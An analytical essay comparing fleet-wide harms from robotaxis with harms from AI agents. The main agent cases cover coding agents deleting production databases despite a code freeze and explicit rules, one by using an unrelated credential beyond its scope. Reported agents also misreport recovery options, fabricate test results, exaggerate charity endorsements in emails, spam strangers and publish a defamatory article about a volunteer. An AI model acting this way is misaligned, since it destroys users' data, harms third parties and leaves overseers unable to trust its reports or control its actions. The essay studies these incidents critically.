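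These delays weaken the claim that a car harms only what is near it. The claim holds for collisions, but a stationary car that blocks an ambulance can harm a patient on the other side of the city. The harm is still limited, because it depends on who needs to use that street before somebody moves the car. But it grows faster than the number of cars, because drivers can go round one blocked junction, but several can cut off the detours as well. According to a post for Stanford CIS, some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, so a company might have to free particular cars before it could move others, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

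Waymo and its critics drew different lessons from the outage. Waymo stressed that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and told the commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue for its rulemaking. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules on remote operations and for backup capacity in a catastrophic failure (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

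The critics have the better case. The 7,000 crossings show that a car on its own usually handles a dark signal well, but they don't measure how many cars were waiting at the same time, which is what affected fire crews. The blackout also weakened the cars' backup, because it made remote assistance slower when the cars needed more of it.

To address this shared weakness, Waymo now has an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can act sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives every car there the information it needs to cross with fewer requests. Waymo told the supervisors that it had increased training for its emergency hotline staff and set up a system for ranking urgent problems, but it did not say when it would have more capacity to respond.

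### Crowds and floods

Heavy traffic later stopped many Waymo cars, as the blackout had. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens got stuck after a fireworks display in the Presidio, a park in the north of the city. Some ran out of power and needed towing. The outlet reported no injuries.

Rain has been a more lasting problem. In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after a robotaxi drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company sent out a software update but later had to pause its service in Atlanta, where another car had driven into a flooded street. In November, several of its cars stalled during heavy rain in San Francisco, one in a flooded crosswalk, and Waymo halted the service there for a day.

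Floods and blackouts also cause problems for human drivers, but people react in different ways. At a flooded road, one driver turns back, another takes a side street, and a third drives through the water. Cars with the same software tend to make the same decision in the same conditions, so a weakness that would affect a few human drivers can affect much of a fleet. An update can correct all the cars at once, but if it is incomplete, they all keep the remaining weakness.

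Unlike a hidden software fault, a shared outside condition is sometimes predictable. When forecasters predicted more storms for the week of Thanksgiving, Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 am on Monday 23 November, before the worst of the weather. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that the company had discussed the forecast with the mayor for several days. While parked in their depots, the cars couldn't block fire trucks, but the pause also left people without a ride.

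### Copies, connections and the size of a failure

If the machines do not affect one another, the total harm is roughly the number that fail multiplied by the average harm from each:

H = n × h

In a collision, speed and mass limit h, the harm from one car, but not n, the number of cars. That number depends on how many copies of the machine exist and what connects them. The table gives n for each of the four main cases and the boundary that kept it from being larger.

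| Case | Machines | What they shared | What limited the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep recall, 2015 | About 1.4 million exposed | Radio software with a mobile connection | Which vehicles had the affected radios |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | About 8.5 million crashed | One faulty file | Which Windows machines received it |
| San Francisco, 2025 | 829 cars in the area, with 1,593 stops | A blackout and a remote assistance team | The area without power |
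| Wuhan, 2026 | More than 100 stopped | Probably a cloud service | Unknown, as the cause is not public |

The machines that escaped are good evidence that a machine's exposure depended on its software and its connection. Computers running Linux or macOS escaped the CrowdStrike outage because they do not use the file, even when they were on the same desks as machines that crashed. A Windows computer with the same software as those machines also escaped if it was switched off, and therefore disconnected, until CrowdStrike withdrew the file. A Jeep with a different radio was as heavy and as fast as one in the recall, but the flaw did not expose it to remote attack.

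None of these differences depends on who was driving or whether the machine made decisions. The Jeeps had human drivers, the robotaxis had none, and the Falcon sensor was only reading a configuration file. Replication put the same weakness in many machines, and a connection or a common event triggered it in many of them at once. Cars and computers can both fail this way, but they differ in the harm one failed machine can do. A car can injure the people near it or block their way, while the harm from a computer depends on what people and other systems relied on it to do.

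## Production databases deleted by coding agents

A production database holds the live records a company needs to operate, such as bookings, payments and customer accounts. Programmers normally test changes in a separate development or staging environment so that mistakes do not affect customers. In July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents deleted production databases without being asked. Both users got their data back, so the cases can be used to test whether harm from software is always wider or longer-lasting than harm from a car.

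### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was trying out Replit, a platform where people build apps by instructing an AI agent. He had worked with the agent for nine days on a web app whose database also ran on Replit, according to an article reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a University of Alicante blog post.

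Fortune (2025) reported that a "code and action freeze" was in force, which should have prevented any change to live systems. SFist (2025) reported that Lemkin had also told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it. But the agent still had access to the live database during the freeze, and it ran commands that erased data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

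The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone for good. Jack Vanlightly writes in an essay on repairing damage from AI errors that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that returns an app and its database to an earlier checkpoint. Such a rollback discards every change made since the checkpoint, so even a successful one can lose recent work.

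Lemkin had other reasons to doubt the agent's answer. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry says the agent had also reportedly fabricated data and test results. Many reports quoted its statement that it had "panicked", but this is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model asked for an explanation can produce a plausible one whether or not it is true.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said an agent working in development had deleted production data, which "should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit would separate development databases from production ones. Separation is a stronger safeguard than another instruction, because it still works when the agent does not follow instructions.

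### PocketOS, April 2026

The PocketOS case has a fuller record because the customer and its hosting company both published accounts. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage. The agent's rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked for them.

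To delete the volume, the agent needed a credential for Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found a token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete storage. The volume held the production database, but the agent later said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Railway's system required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

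The agent called deleting a volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such a confession does not show that the system understood the consequences. But a Railway employee had also described deletion by this command as immediate and permanent, in a reply on the company's support forum to a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026).

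PocketOS's information turned out to survive in several places.

| Source of the data | How complete it was | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Production volume | Current | The agent deleted it on Friday |
| Backups attached to the volume | Unknown | Crane lost access to them at the same moment |
| An older backup | Three months out of date | Crane restored it by Saturday |
| Payment records, calendars and emails | Partial | Crane and his customers used them to rebuild bookings by hand |
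| Data recovered by Railway | Apparently complete | Railway had recovered it by Monday |

Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer had all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) says the data was recovered "apparently in full" and quotes Crane's message of 27 April announcing the recovery. Railway had a commercial interest in presenting the recovery as complete. Crane's confirmation is stronger evidence because two days earlier he had been publicly attacking Railway and had contacted lawyers.

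*An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours. Crane's post gives the same figure for the time since the deletion, but he wrote it while Railway was still looking for the data. By then his customers were working from the old backup, which had large gaps, and they were without the complete data for about three days.

### How engineers restore a database

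The simplest protection is a backup, a copy of the database at a particular time. Railway's *Backups* offers daily, weekly and monthly schedules. Restoring a backup loses everything written since it was made. With one backup a day, a deletion at a random time loses 12 hours of records on average and 24 at most.

A snapshot also captures the data at one moment, but many systems keep it in the same storage as the original and save only what has changed. This makes a snapshot quick to take and useful for reversing a bad edit. It is little help if someone deletes that storage.

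A transaction log, which lists every change to the database in order, can fill most of the gap between backups. To recover, an engineer starts a new database from the last full backup and replays the logged changes up to just before the mistake. DBOS's *Database Application Disaster Recovery Made Easy* describes this method for Postgres, a widely used database program.

Railway offers the same kind of recovery for MySQL, another database program, and can restore a database to any second within its seven-day archive. Suppose the last full backup ran at 2 am and an agent deleted a table at 3:00:09 pm. Restoring the backup alone would lose 13 hours of records. With the log, an engineer could set the recovery target to 3:00:09 pm and recover everything up to the start of that second. This works only if the backup and the log survive, so Railway's system uploads log files to separate storage before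 removing them from the volume.

### When one permission covers the backups too

A backup protects data only if it does not fail along with the original. If two disks in different places each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given month, the chance that both fail that month is 1 in a million. But if an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of issuing a command that deletes both copies, the chance of losing both is 1 in 1,000. The command is a common cause of failure, as the blackout was for Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

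The developer Alexey Grigorev lost a database in a similar way. He was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with Terraform, a program that creates and removes servers and databases according to a written description. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that he gave the agent a description that covered both an existing website and the new one he was building. The agent then ran Terraform's "destroy" command, which removed both sites, two and a half years of records and the snapshots he had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped him restore the data within about a day.

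In both cases the hosting company could recover data that the customer could not. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whatever the customer's settings, although he does not say which copy Railway used for PocketOS. He adds that the deletion command had made the customer's own backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, so Crane's claim that the agent deleted all those backups may be too strong.

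Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab replied that narrower kinds existed, but admitted that the setup process had not made the choice obvious. Railway is the better source on which tokens it offered, but the workspace and project tokens Abdelwahab lists limit where a program can act, and Crane also complained about what it can do there. A token confined to staging would have prevented this deletion, but one for managing the production system's domains might still have allowed it.

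Customers cannot count on a host to recover their data. The Russian news site SecurityLab reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a developer's production database after mistaking it for a test database, and that backups saved only part of the data. In *PostgreSQL Service Crashed and Recent Data Is Missing After Restart*, another thread on Railway's forum, a customer received an automated reply saying that the company had no internal snapshots unless the customer had turned on backups. That is hard to reconcile with Abdelwahab's account of disaster backups, and the automated reply may be wrong, but a customer who believed it would have had little reason to keep asking.

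Railway has since changed the command so that customers can reverse a deletion for 48 hours, as they already could on its website.

### What restoring the data did not undo

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that no longer had records of who they were. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct their bookings. The records were recovered on Monday, but the hours people had spent on emergency work or waiting for a car were still lost. Crane does not estimate the businesses' losses or say how many renters had to wait.

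The temporary repair also caused problems. PocketOS's newest customers were missing from the three-month-old backup, but the payment service Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks. Recovering the full data probably made that easier, but bookings entered over the weekend would have existed only in the temporary database, and somebody would have had to merge them with the recovered records.

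The Replit deletion was easier to fix. The executives and companies were entries in Lemkin's database, whereas the rental businesses depended on PocketOS to serve their customers. Most of the known harm in the Replit case was to Lemkin, who lost time and trust in the product. At PocketOS, the harm spread to other businesses because they needed the missing records, even though the agent had not sent them anything.

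### Lost data compared with physical injury

The PocketOS deletion affected more people than the Cruise crash, which injured one pedestrian. But the harm to each person was probably much less serious, and most of it seems to have ended within days or weeks. Railway could replace the missing records because a copy of a booking works as well as the original. Cruise had no comparable way to undo the pedestrian's injuries. The crash therefore ranks as far worse if incidents are compared by the most serious harm to any one person, rather than by the number of people affected.

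Data loss can still be severe. If an agent deleted a hospital's list of patients' medicines, a patient might get the wrong dose before anyone restored the list, and the injury could be as permanent as one from a crash. A car can also do harm that is easy to reverse, such as denting a bumper. The severity of a failure depends on its effects on people, which can't be determined just from whether a vehicle or an agent caused it.

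These cases also do not show how often companies recover deleted data. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, compiles its incident monitor from news coverage. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports "significant data loss" in an AI-written summary dated the day Crane announced the recovery. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that accepts public submissions and groups press reports by incident, does mention the recovery. Neither organisation sells backup services, but both collections depend heavily on cases that become public. A company that restores its data in ten minutes has little reason to announce the mistake, and one that loses everything may prefer to hide it, so the collections could understate or overstate how often data is recovered.

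Deletion is also easier to reverse than a leak, because one complete surviving copy may be enough to restore everything. If an agent passes the same data to outsiders, the harm can continue as long as there is one copy that the company cannot find or delete.

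## Passwords, keys and data copied by coding agents

*I leaked secrets* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes an AI coding assistant that sent a file of production passwords to an outside AI service in ten sessions over three weeks, and also leaked tokens for human resources systems. The account appears to come from NordLayer, since TechRadar lists the company and its product AI Scout among the article's topics. NordLayer sells network security to businesses, so it benefits from publicising leaks. A log of the files the assistant opened would be better evidence than its admission that it had leaked secrets, which proves as little as the Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked".

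During a routine code review, the assistant could not find a configuration file, so it read all the variables stored on the computer, including live passwords. A coding assistant usually runs on the developer's machine, but its model usually runs on an AI company's servers, and the assistant sends what it reads there. With such a tool, opening a file of passwords also gives it to another company, even if the assistant doesn't attack or publish anything.

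Udinmwen attributes the repetition to agents' lack of institutional memory. A new session often starts without the earlier conversation, so a warning in one session may have no effect on the next.

Ten sessions can cause less than ten times the harm of one. If the passwords stayed the same, the AI service received ten copies of them, and changing them once would make every copy useless. But if the company had changed them after the first session and saved the new ones in the same file, the second session would have sent those too. The exposure was also narrower than a public leak, because the passwords went only to the company running the AI service.

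### How an approval put passwords on GitHub

GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and the history of every change. Each saved set of changes is called a commit. Anyone can read a public repository.

Anthropic's Claude Code asks permission before it runs most commands. To avoid repeated prompts, a user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". If the user does this for one exact command, Claude Code saves the command word for word, including any password in it, in a settings file in the project folder. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that the security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file on GitHub. About 1% of them, 1,122 files, held at least one real credential. The 1,379 distinct credentials included 379 database passwords and 43 logins for public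 servers.

The settings file should have stayed on the developer's computer. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* explains that Claude Code adds the file to a list that Git, the program that records changes to the project, should ignore. But that list is part of the developer's personal settings and is not copied with the project. If a colleague copies the project to another laptop, Git may include the settings file in the next commit made on that laptop.

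Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, argued that people must have created the exposed files by hand. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, disagreed. It checked about 3,000 cases and found every credential in a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt writes, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026). This is good evidence that Claude Code wrote the entries, but not that it published them. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that Claude was named as co-author of the commit that changed the file in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories.

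Apiiro did not test whether the credentials worked, although one organisation confirmed that its key did. GitGuardian counted 31,088 distinct credentials from these files, and 5,343 of them (17%) worked when it detected them. Its total is much larger than Apiiro's because it covers everything uploaded between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, while Apiiro counted the files that were public in the first three days of that November. In GitGuardian's data, monthly leaks fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, and the company said it did not know why.

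### Where the copies are

Once a credential has leaked, its owner has to consider copies in places that different people control.

| Place | Who can delete the copy |
|---|---|
| Session logs and agents' notes | The developer, who may not know that they contain it |
| An AI provider's storage | The provider, under its own retention rules |
| Repository history | The repository's owner, by rewriting the history |
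| Forks, which are copies of a repository under another account | The owner of each fork, or the hosting company |
| Published software packages | The publisher, but not on machines that have already downloaded them |
| Caches and backups | Whoever runs each system |

Session logs can become public with the rest of a project. Apiiro found credentials in chat transcripts, agents' memory files and handover notes. It counted 2,539 credentials in total after adding the transcripts, older versions of the settings file and a related file that teams share on purpose. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,122 credentials in the current settings files, but 1,122 is the number of files.

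Deleting a key from a Git repository removes it only from the current version, because Git keeps every earlier one. This is what people most often misunderstand. In a test that GitGuardian ran on a simulated repository, an AI agent recovered a key that had been deleted one commit after it was added, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026). Apiiro's study found hundreds of credentials that survived only in the history of deleted files.

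A fork is a copy of a repository, and it can remain after the original is deleted. The security company Wiz examined 50 leading AI companies and found that 65% of them had leaked verified credentials on GitHub, many in deleted forks and other obscure places. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* reports that one token in a deleted fork gave access to about a thousand private AI models.

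Packaged software spreads the copies further, because other people download it. The security company Lakera checked about 46,500 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Of these, 428 contained the Claude Code settings file and 30 exposed working credentials, bdtechtalks reports in *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*. GitGuardian found the same token in 559 versions of one program on Docker Hub, which distributes ready-to-run programs.

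A single computer can hold many copies of the same credential. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analysed data from Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that used infected npm packages to steal credentials from 6,943 machines. Each working credential appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files and tool caches. More than half of the machines were servers that build and test software automatically, rather than developers' laptops.

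Backups help after a deletion but can make a leak worse. The old backup that let PocketOS's customers keep working would also have preserved any password stored in it. An *irrecallable copy* is one that its sender can no longer be sure of finding or deleting. After a public leak, the owner usually has to assume that at least one exists.

### Why revoking a key differs from deleting it

Revoking a key makes the service reject it from then on, so every copy stops working, including copies nobody knows about. Deleting a copy leaves the others working.

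A single working copy of a key is enough to let an intruder in. Suppose a developer has to delete eight copies and has a 95% chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of finding all eight is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, which leaves roughly a one in three chance that at least one copy survives.

GitGuardian scanned Docker registries (stores of packaged programs) that companies had left open to the public by mistake. About 18% of the registries became inaccessible within weeks of the scan. In several of those cases the credentials found in them still worked, so the owners had closed the registry without revoking credentials that strangers might already have copied.

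Revoking a copied key is difficult because legitimate programs use the same key. If an online shop revokes its database key before giving its website a new one, the website stops working. A company therefore has to find every program that depends on the key first, and GitGuardian writes that many teams do nothing rather than risk breaking something.

Someone other than the owner can sometimes act on a leak. GitGuardian and Google matched leaked private keys to certificates, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine. GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 affected organisations, and fewer than 10% responded. The researchers then contacted the authorities that issue certificates, which revoked all the affected ones. Half of Wiz's warnings to AI companies also went unanswered or undelivered. Having an issuer revoke a key without waiting for the owner may therefore do more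 good than sending another warning.

Revoking a key does not undo what someone has already done with it. An intruder still has any data they copied, and may have created a new account or key that can keep working after the company revokes the original. Help Net Security therefore advises companies to check everything created with the leaked identity while it was exposed.

### Data that nobody can revoke

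Copied personal data and trade secrets can't be revoked as passwords and keys can, because people can use them without any service having to accept them. A hospital can replace the password to its patient database in minutes, but anyone who has already copied the records can still read the patients' diagnoses.

One of the credentials Apiiro found was the owner's password for the cloud database of a medical-records app. If the app's operators changed the password before anyone else used it, the leak may have done no harm to patients. But if someone had already copied the records, changing it would have protected only records added later.

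A similar problem arose with OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread quickly among developers in January 2026. GitGuardian found more than 180 leaked credentials in its users' public folders. One of them, a token for the document-sharing service Notion, exposed all of a healthcare company's internal documentation. The company could revoke the token, but it could not take back any documents that someone had already read or downloaded.

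The line between credentials and data is somewhat blurred. A bank can replace a card number, which makes it more like a password than a date of birth. Some information also loses its value over time, as next month's price list does once the month begins. If a company encrypted its data before the leak and kept the key safe, outsiders may have a copy that they can't read. A court can forbid a competitor to use a stolen formula, but that helps only if the company knows who has it.

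### How often credentials leak

GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new credentials in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Its software searches for the patterns that particular services use in their keys and applies machine learning to less regular strings, such as passwords. The company reprocessed its data back to 2021 with the current software, so better detection alone does not explain the growth. GitGuardian sells such detection software, so it benefits if the problem looks large, and its method leaves room for judgement about what counts as a real credential.

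Pattern matching also misses some leaks. Of Apiiro's 1,122 files, gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643, but neither of these widely used scanners flagged the remaining 215. A password that someone typed into a command may look like an ordinary word.

To compare AI-assisted work with the rest, GitGuardian identified commits that listed Claude Code as a co-author.

| GitGuardian's measure for 2025 | Claude Code commits | Comparison |
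|---|---|---|
| Commits that exposed a credential, whole year | 3.2% | 1.5% of all public commits |
| Credentials per 1,000 commits, August peak | 31 | About 13 in human-only commits |
| Credentials per 1,000 commits, December | 13 | About the same |

The yearly and monthly figures are inconsistent. The yearly rate of 3.2%, or 32 per 1,000, is higher than the rate for any month, which is impossible for an average. It should be well below the peak, since most Claude Code commits came late in the year, when the rate was falling. GitGuardian probably counted them differently. Both sets of figures still suggest that Claude Code commits leaked about twice as often for part of 2025, and the monthly figures suggest that the gap had closed by December.

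Commit size may explain part of the gap. From April, Claude Code commits averaged about twice as many lines as the others, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the year. A commit with twice as much code has more places for a password, so the rate per line may have been close to normal. The comparison group may also include AI-assisted work, because commits without a co-author label look human-written.

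A normal leak rate can still produce many leaks when there are many commits. Claude Code commits rose from 22 in January 2025 to 2.16 million in December. At 13 credentials per 1,000 commits, about 28,000 credentials leaked in December. The volume of commits also explains how leaks from the settings file could peak in April 2026, after the overall rate had fallen to the human level.

People still do much of this copying themselves. Radware's *The New .env* examined the instruction files that coding agents read at the start of a session and found that a person had typed in the key in more than eight out of ten cases. Credentials can also be exposed without an agent. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that a contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had put credentials for internal systems in a public repository. A researcher suspected that he was using the repository to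 move files between his work laptop and his home computer. Many of the passwords were the name of a system followed by the current year, so an intruder might have guessed them anyway.

### How long leaked credentials keep working

In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials that it had confirmed as working in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. A year earlier the share had been nearly 70%. At that rate, it would take nearly eight years for half of the remaining credentials to stop working.

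The report also states this result as "64% of secrets leaked in 2022", which is too broad because the retest excluded credentials that had already stopped working when GitGuardian first checked them. It therefore left out owners who reacted within minutes. GitGuardian also estimates that about 10% of working credentials have little potential for harm, for example because they open only a test system.

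A scan of public projects on the code-hosting site GitLab, published by the security company Truffle Security in November 2025, supports the finding that some credentials last for years. According to NHIMG, a website about machine credentials, some of the credentials that still worked dated from as far back as 2009. Many organisations revoked theirs after the researcher, Luke Marshall, alerted them.

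Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* cites a much shorter figure from a report by the telecoms company Verizon, a median of 94 days to fix a leaked credential in a public repository. If owners had fixed half of GitGuardian's credentials within 94 days, 64% could not still have worked years later. The two companies must have measured different groups, and Verizon's median may cover only the leaks that somebody eventually fixed. Even so, an intruder can act in far less than 94 days.

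### How quickly someone can use one

In early November 2026, Microsoft disclosed an attack in which an AI agent searched public GitHub, found a leaked credential and logged in with it. Five minutes after starting the search, the agent was taking data from Azure Key Vault, where companies store other credentials. Help Net Security reported the case from GitGuardian's point of view, but the timing comes from Microsoft.

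Revoking the first credential would not disable any others that the agent took from the vault. The company would have to revoke each of those separately, and any of them might give access to another system. So one leaked key can affect systems that the person or agent who leaked it never used.

GitGuardian planted nine credentials in a simulated repository and asked an agent to examine it, sometimes without mentioning credentials. Whenever the agent investigated, it began looking for credentials within 6 to 13 seconds. It found eight of the nine but refused to use them.

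In both cases, the time was measured from the start of the agent's search, when the key might already have been public for an hour or for three years. To measure the time from exposure to first misuse, a researcher would have to publish a decoy credential, which gives access to nothing valuable but alerts the researcher when anyone tries it. Microsoft's five-minute figure shows only how little time an owner may have once someone starts looking.

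### A key found in minutes and revoked after a day

If a coding agent publishes the key to a database of 200,000 customer records, and a stranger can copy 10,000 records an hour, revoking the key can still protect the records that haven't been copied.

| Time | Event | Effect of revoking the key at 10:00 on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | The agent publishes the key and finishes its task | The published key no longer works |
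| 10:04 | A stranger's program finds and copies the key | The copy no longer works |
| 10:09 | The stranger starts copying customer records | None, because the copying ends before the revocation |
| 10:30 | The stranger creates a second account with its own password | None, because the account does not use the key |
| 11:00 | A developer deletes the key from the current version | Copies in the history and elsewhere no longer work |
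| Tuesday 06:09 | The stranger has all the records | None |
| 10:00 | The company revokes the key | |
| 10:20 | The stranger logs in with the second account | None, until the company finds and closes the account |

The number of records lost depends on the time between first use and revocation:

records lost = the smaller of 200,000 and 10,000 × hours of access

If the developer had revoked the key at 11:00 on Monday instead of only deleting it, and the company had also closed the second account, the stranger would have had access for 51 minutes and obtained about 8,500 records. Revoking the key within the first nine minutes would have protected all the records, but only an automatic system or a very alert developer could have acted that quickly.

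Stopping the agent at 10:01 on Monday would have made no difference, because it had already finished. Unlike in the Cruise crash, most of the harm happens afterwards, and a stranger causes it.

Revoking the key on Tuesday is still worthwhile, even though the stranger already has the records. It stops anyone else who finds the key from reading new records, changing existing ones or deleting the database. Otherwise, somebody searching the repository's history years later might still be able to log in. All the company can do for the 200,000 customers is tell them what the stranger knows, so that they can watch for fraud.

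## Emails and articles sent out by agents

Nobody can take back an agent's false or unwanted message once someone has read it. In late 2025, agents in a public experiment emailed strangers without their consent. In February 2026, another agent published an article attacking a volunteer programmer.

### Emails from the AI Village

The non-profit Sage has run an experiment called the AI Village since April 2025. It gives AI agents open-ended goals, and each agent has its own computer, internet access and email account. One goal was to reduce global poverty as much as possible. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool for checking whether someone qualifies for benefits, and the Claude agents promoted it to charities. For another goal, they wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts about a puzzle game.

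In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, the project's Shoshannah Tekofsky reports that the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails over two weeks. Most contained false statements, but the agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. An earlier version of her post gave 300 as the number sent, which made the emails' reach look several times larger than it was.

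Heifer International was the only charity that answered, and it turned the tool down twice. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 nevertheless told the others that Heifer had "validated" it, and the claim grew from one email to the next. The agents wrote in one email that a senior director at Heifer had tested the tool, and in others that Heifer had adopted it. Opus 4.1 had correctly understood the rejection it received, but eventually wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. The emails about the game mostly started out accurate, but after five or ten of them the agents were inventing testimonials, player numbers and teachers who used the game in class.

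Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sent seven emails, all truthful. That is too few for a fair comparison with the Claude agents, because their first few emails about the game were mostly accurate too.

A false endorsement can harm an organisation that never receives the email. If another charity had relied on Heifer's supposed approval, Heifer's reputation would have been at risk, and Heifer might not have known there was anything to correct. Tekofsky does not report that anyone acted on the claims or that the organisers sent the recipients a correction.

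On 22 December 2025, the organisers asked ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could in a week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the organisers' page on the week, reports hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to developers and educators. An AI model wrote the page's day-by-day account, which carries a warning about inaccuracies. The account gives a tally of 157 acts by Christmas Day and one confirmed positive response, from a business that repairs cane chairs. The agents checked that each email appeared in the "Sent" folder, which showed only that it had been sent.

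By then the agents had a better way of finding email addresses, which was to add ".patch" to the web address of a change on GitHub. This reveals the author's email address even if their profile hides it. The earlier emails had reached fewer people because agents had invented addresses, but nobody had designed that limit, and it weakened as soon as an agent learned to look up real ones.

One recipient was Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. The programmer Simon Willison reconstructed the email from the project's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (2025). The agent reported the email as sent about six minutes after reporting that it had found Pike's address. The email thanked Pike for his work and included a notice that it came from an AI system. Pike wrote that he could not remember the last time he was so angry. According to AI Digest,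 the programmer Dan Abramov asked the agents to discuss the fact that spamming people is not a kindness, and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop."

The email to Pike was a problem because he did not want it. The organisers had no false claim to correct, and an apology from the agent would have been another unsolicited email.

The organisers then told the agents not to send unsolicited email, and later that day banned them from commenting or proposing changes on GitHub. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, admitted in a reply to Willison that they probably should have acted when the agents began writing to charities. Willison first thought they should have disabled the email accounts instead, but then realised that an agent with a web browser could register a free account elsewhere. Replit could block an agent's access to its production databases, but an agent that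 can use the open web can usually find some way to write to strangers.

### The article about Scott Shambaugh

Matplotlib is a free program for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. The volunteers who maintain it require a person who understands each proposed change to take part in submitting it. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun, which ran on the agent software OpenClaw, proposed a small speed improvement. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, closed the proposal. The agent responded with a link to an article it had published about him (Willison, 2026).

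The article was about 1,100 words long. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that the agent had researched his past work and personal information, speculated about his motives and presented invented details as fact. The agent accused him of prejudice and of fearing competition from AI.

The article was partly right, which made it harder to answer. Shambaugh had closed the request because it came from an agent. But he and his colleagues had reserved the task for new programmers to learn from, and he had spent longer writing it up than making the change himself would have taken. Correcting the article therefore meant explaining how the project trains newcomers, which takes longer than accusing someone of prejudice. The volunteers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to use.

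GitHub records show that the agent was active for 59 hours, from the evening of Tuesday 10 February to the morning of Friday 13 February. It published the article about eight hours in. It also wrote a second post on the dispute, then apologised on GitHub and on its own site. The article stayed online after the apology.

The agent's operator left it running for six days after the article appeared, and responded to the first complaints only by telling it to "act more professional". The operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. Stopping the agent sooner would have prevented new posts but would not have taken down the article.

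### Errors in the press coverage

On 13 February, the news site Ars Technica published a story about the dispute that contained quotations Shambaugh had never written. In one, he was quoted as warning that false content can become part of a lasting public record. Dupré, in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, reports the reporter's explanation that he was ill and was trying to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's post with an AI tool. When the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT why, and mistook the resulting paraphrase for Shambaugh's words.

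Two days later, Ars Technica admitted in its *Editor's Note* (2026) that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations. According to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*, Ars removed the story the same day. But a reader's comment on Shambaugh's blog quotes an Ars employee who had written on the Friday that the story was already down. If the comment is accurate, the story was online for only a few hours.

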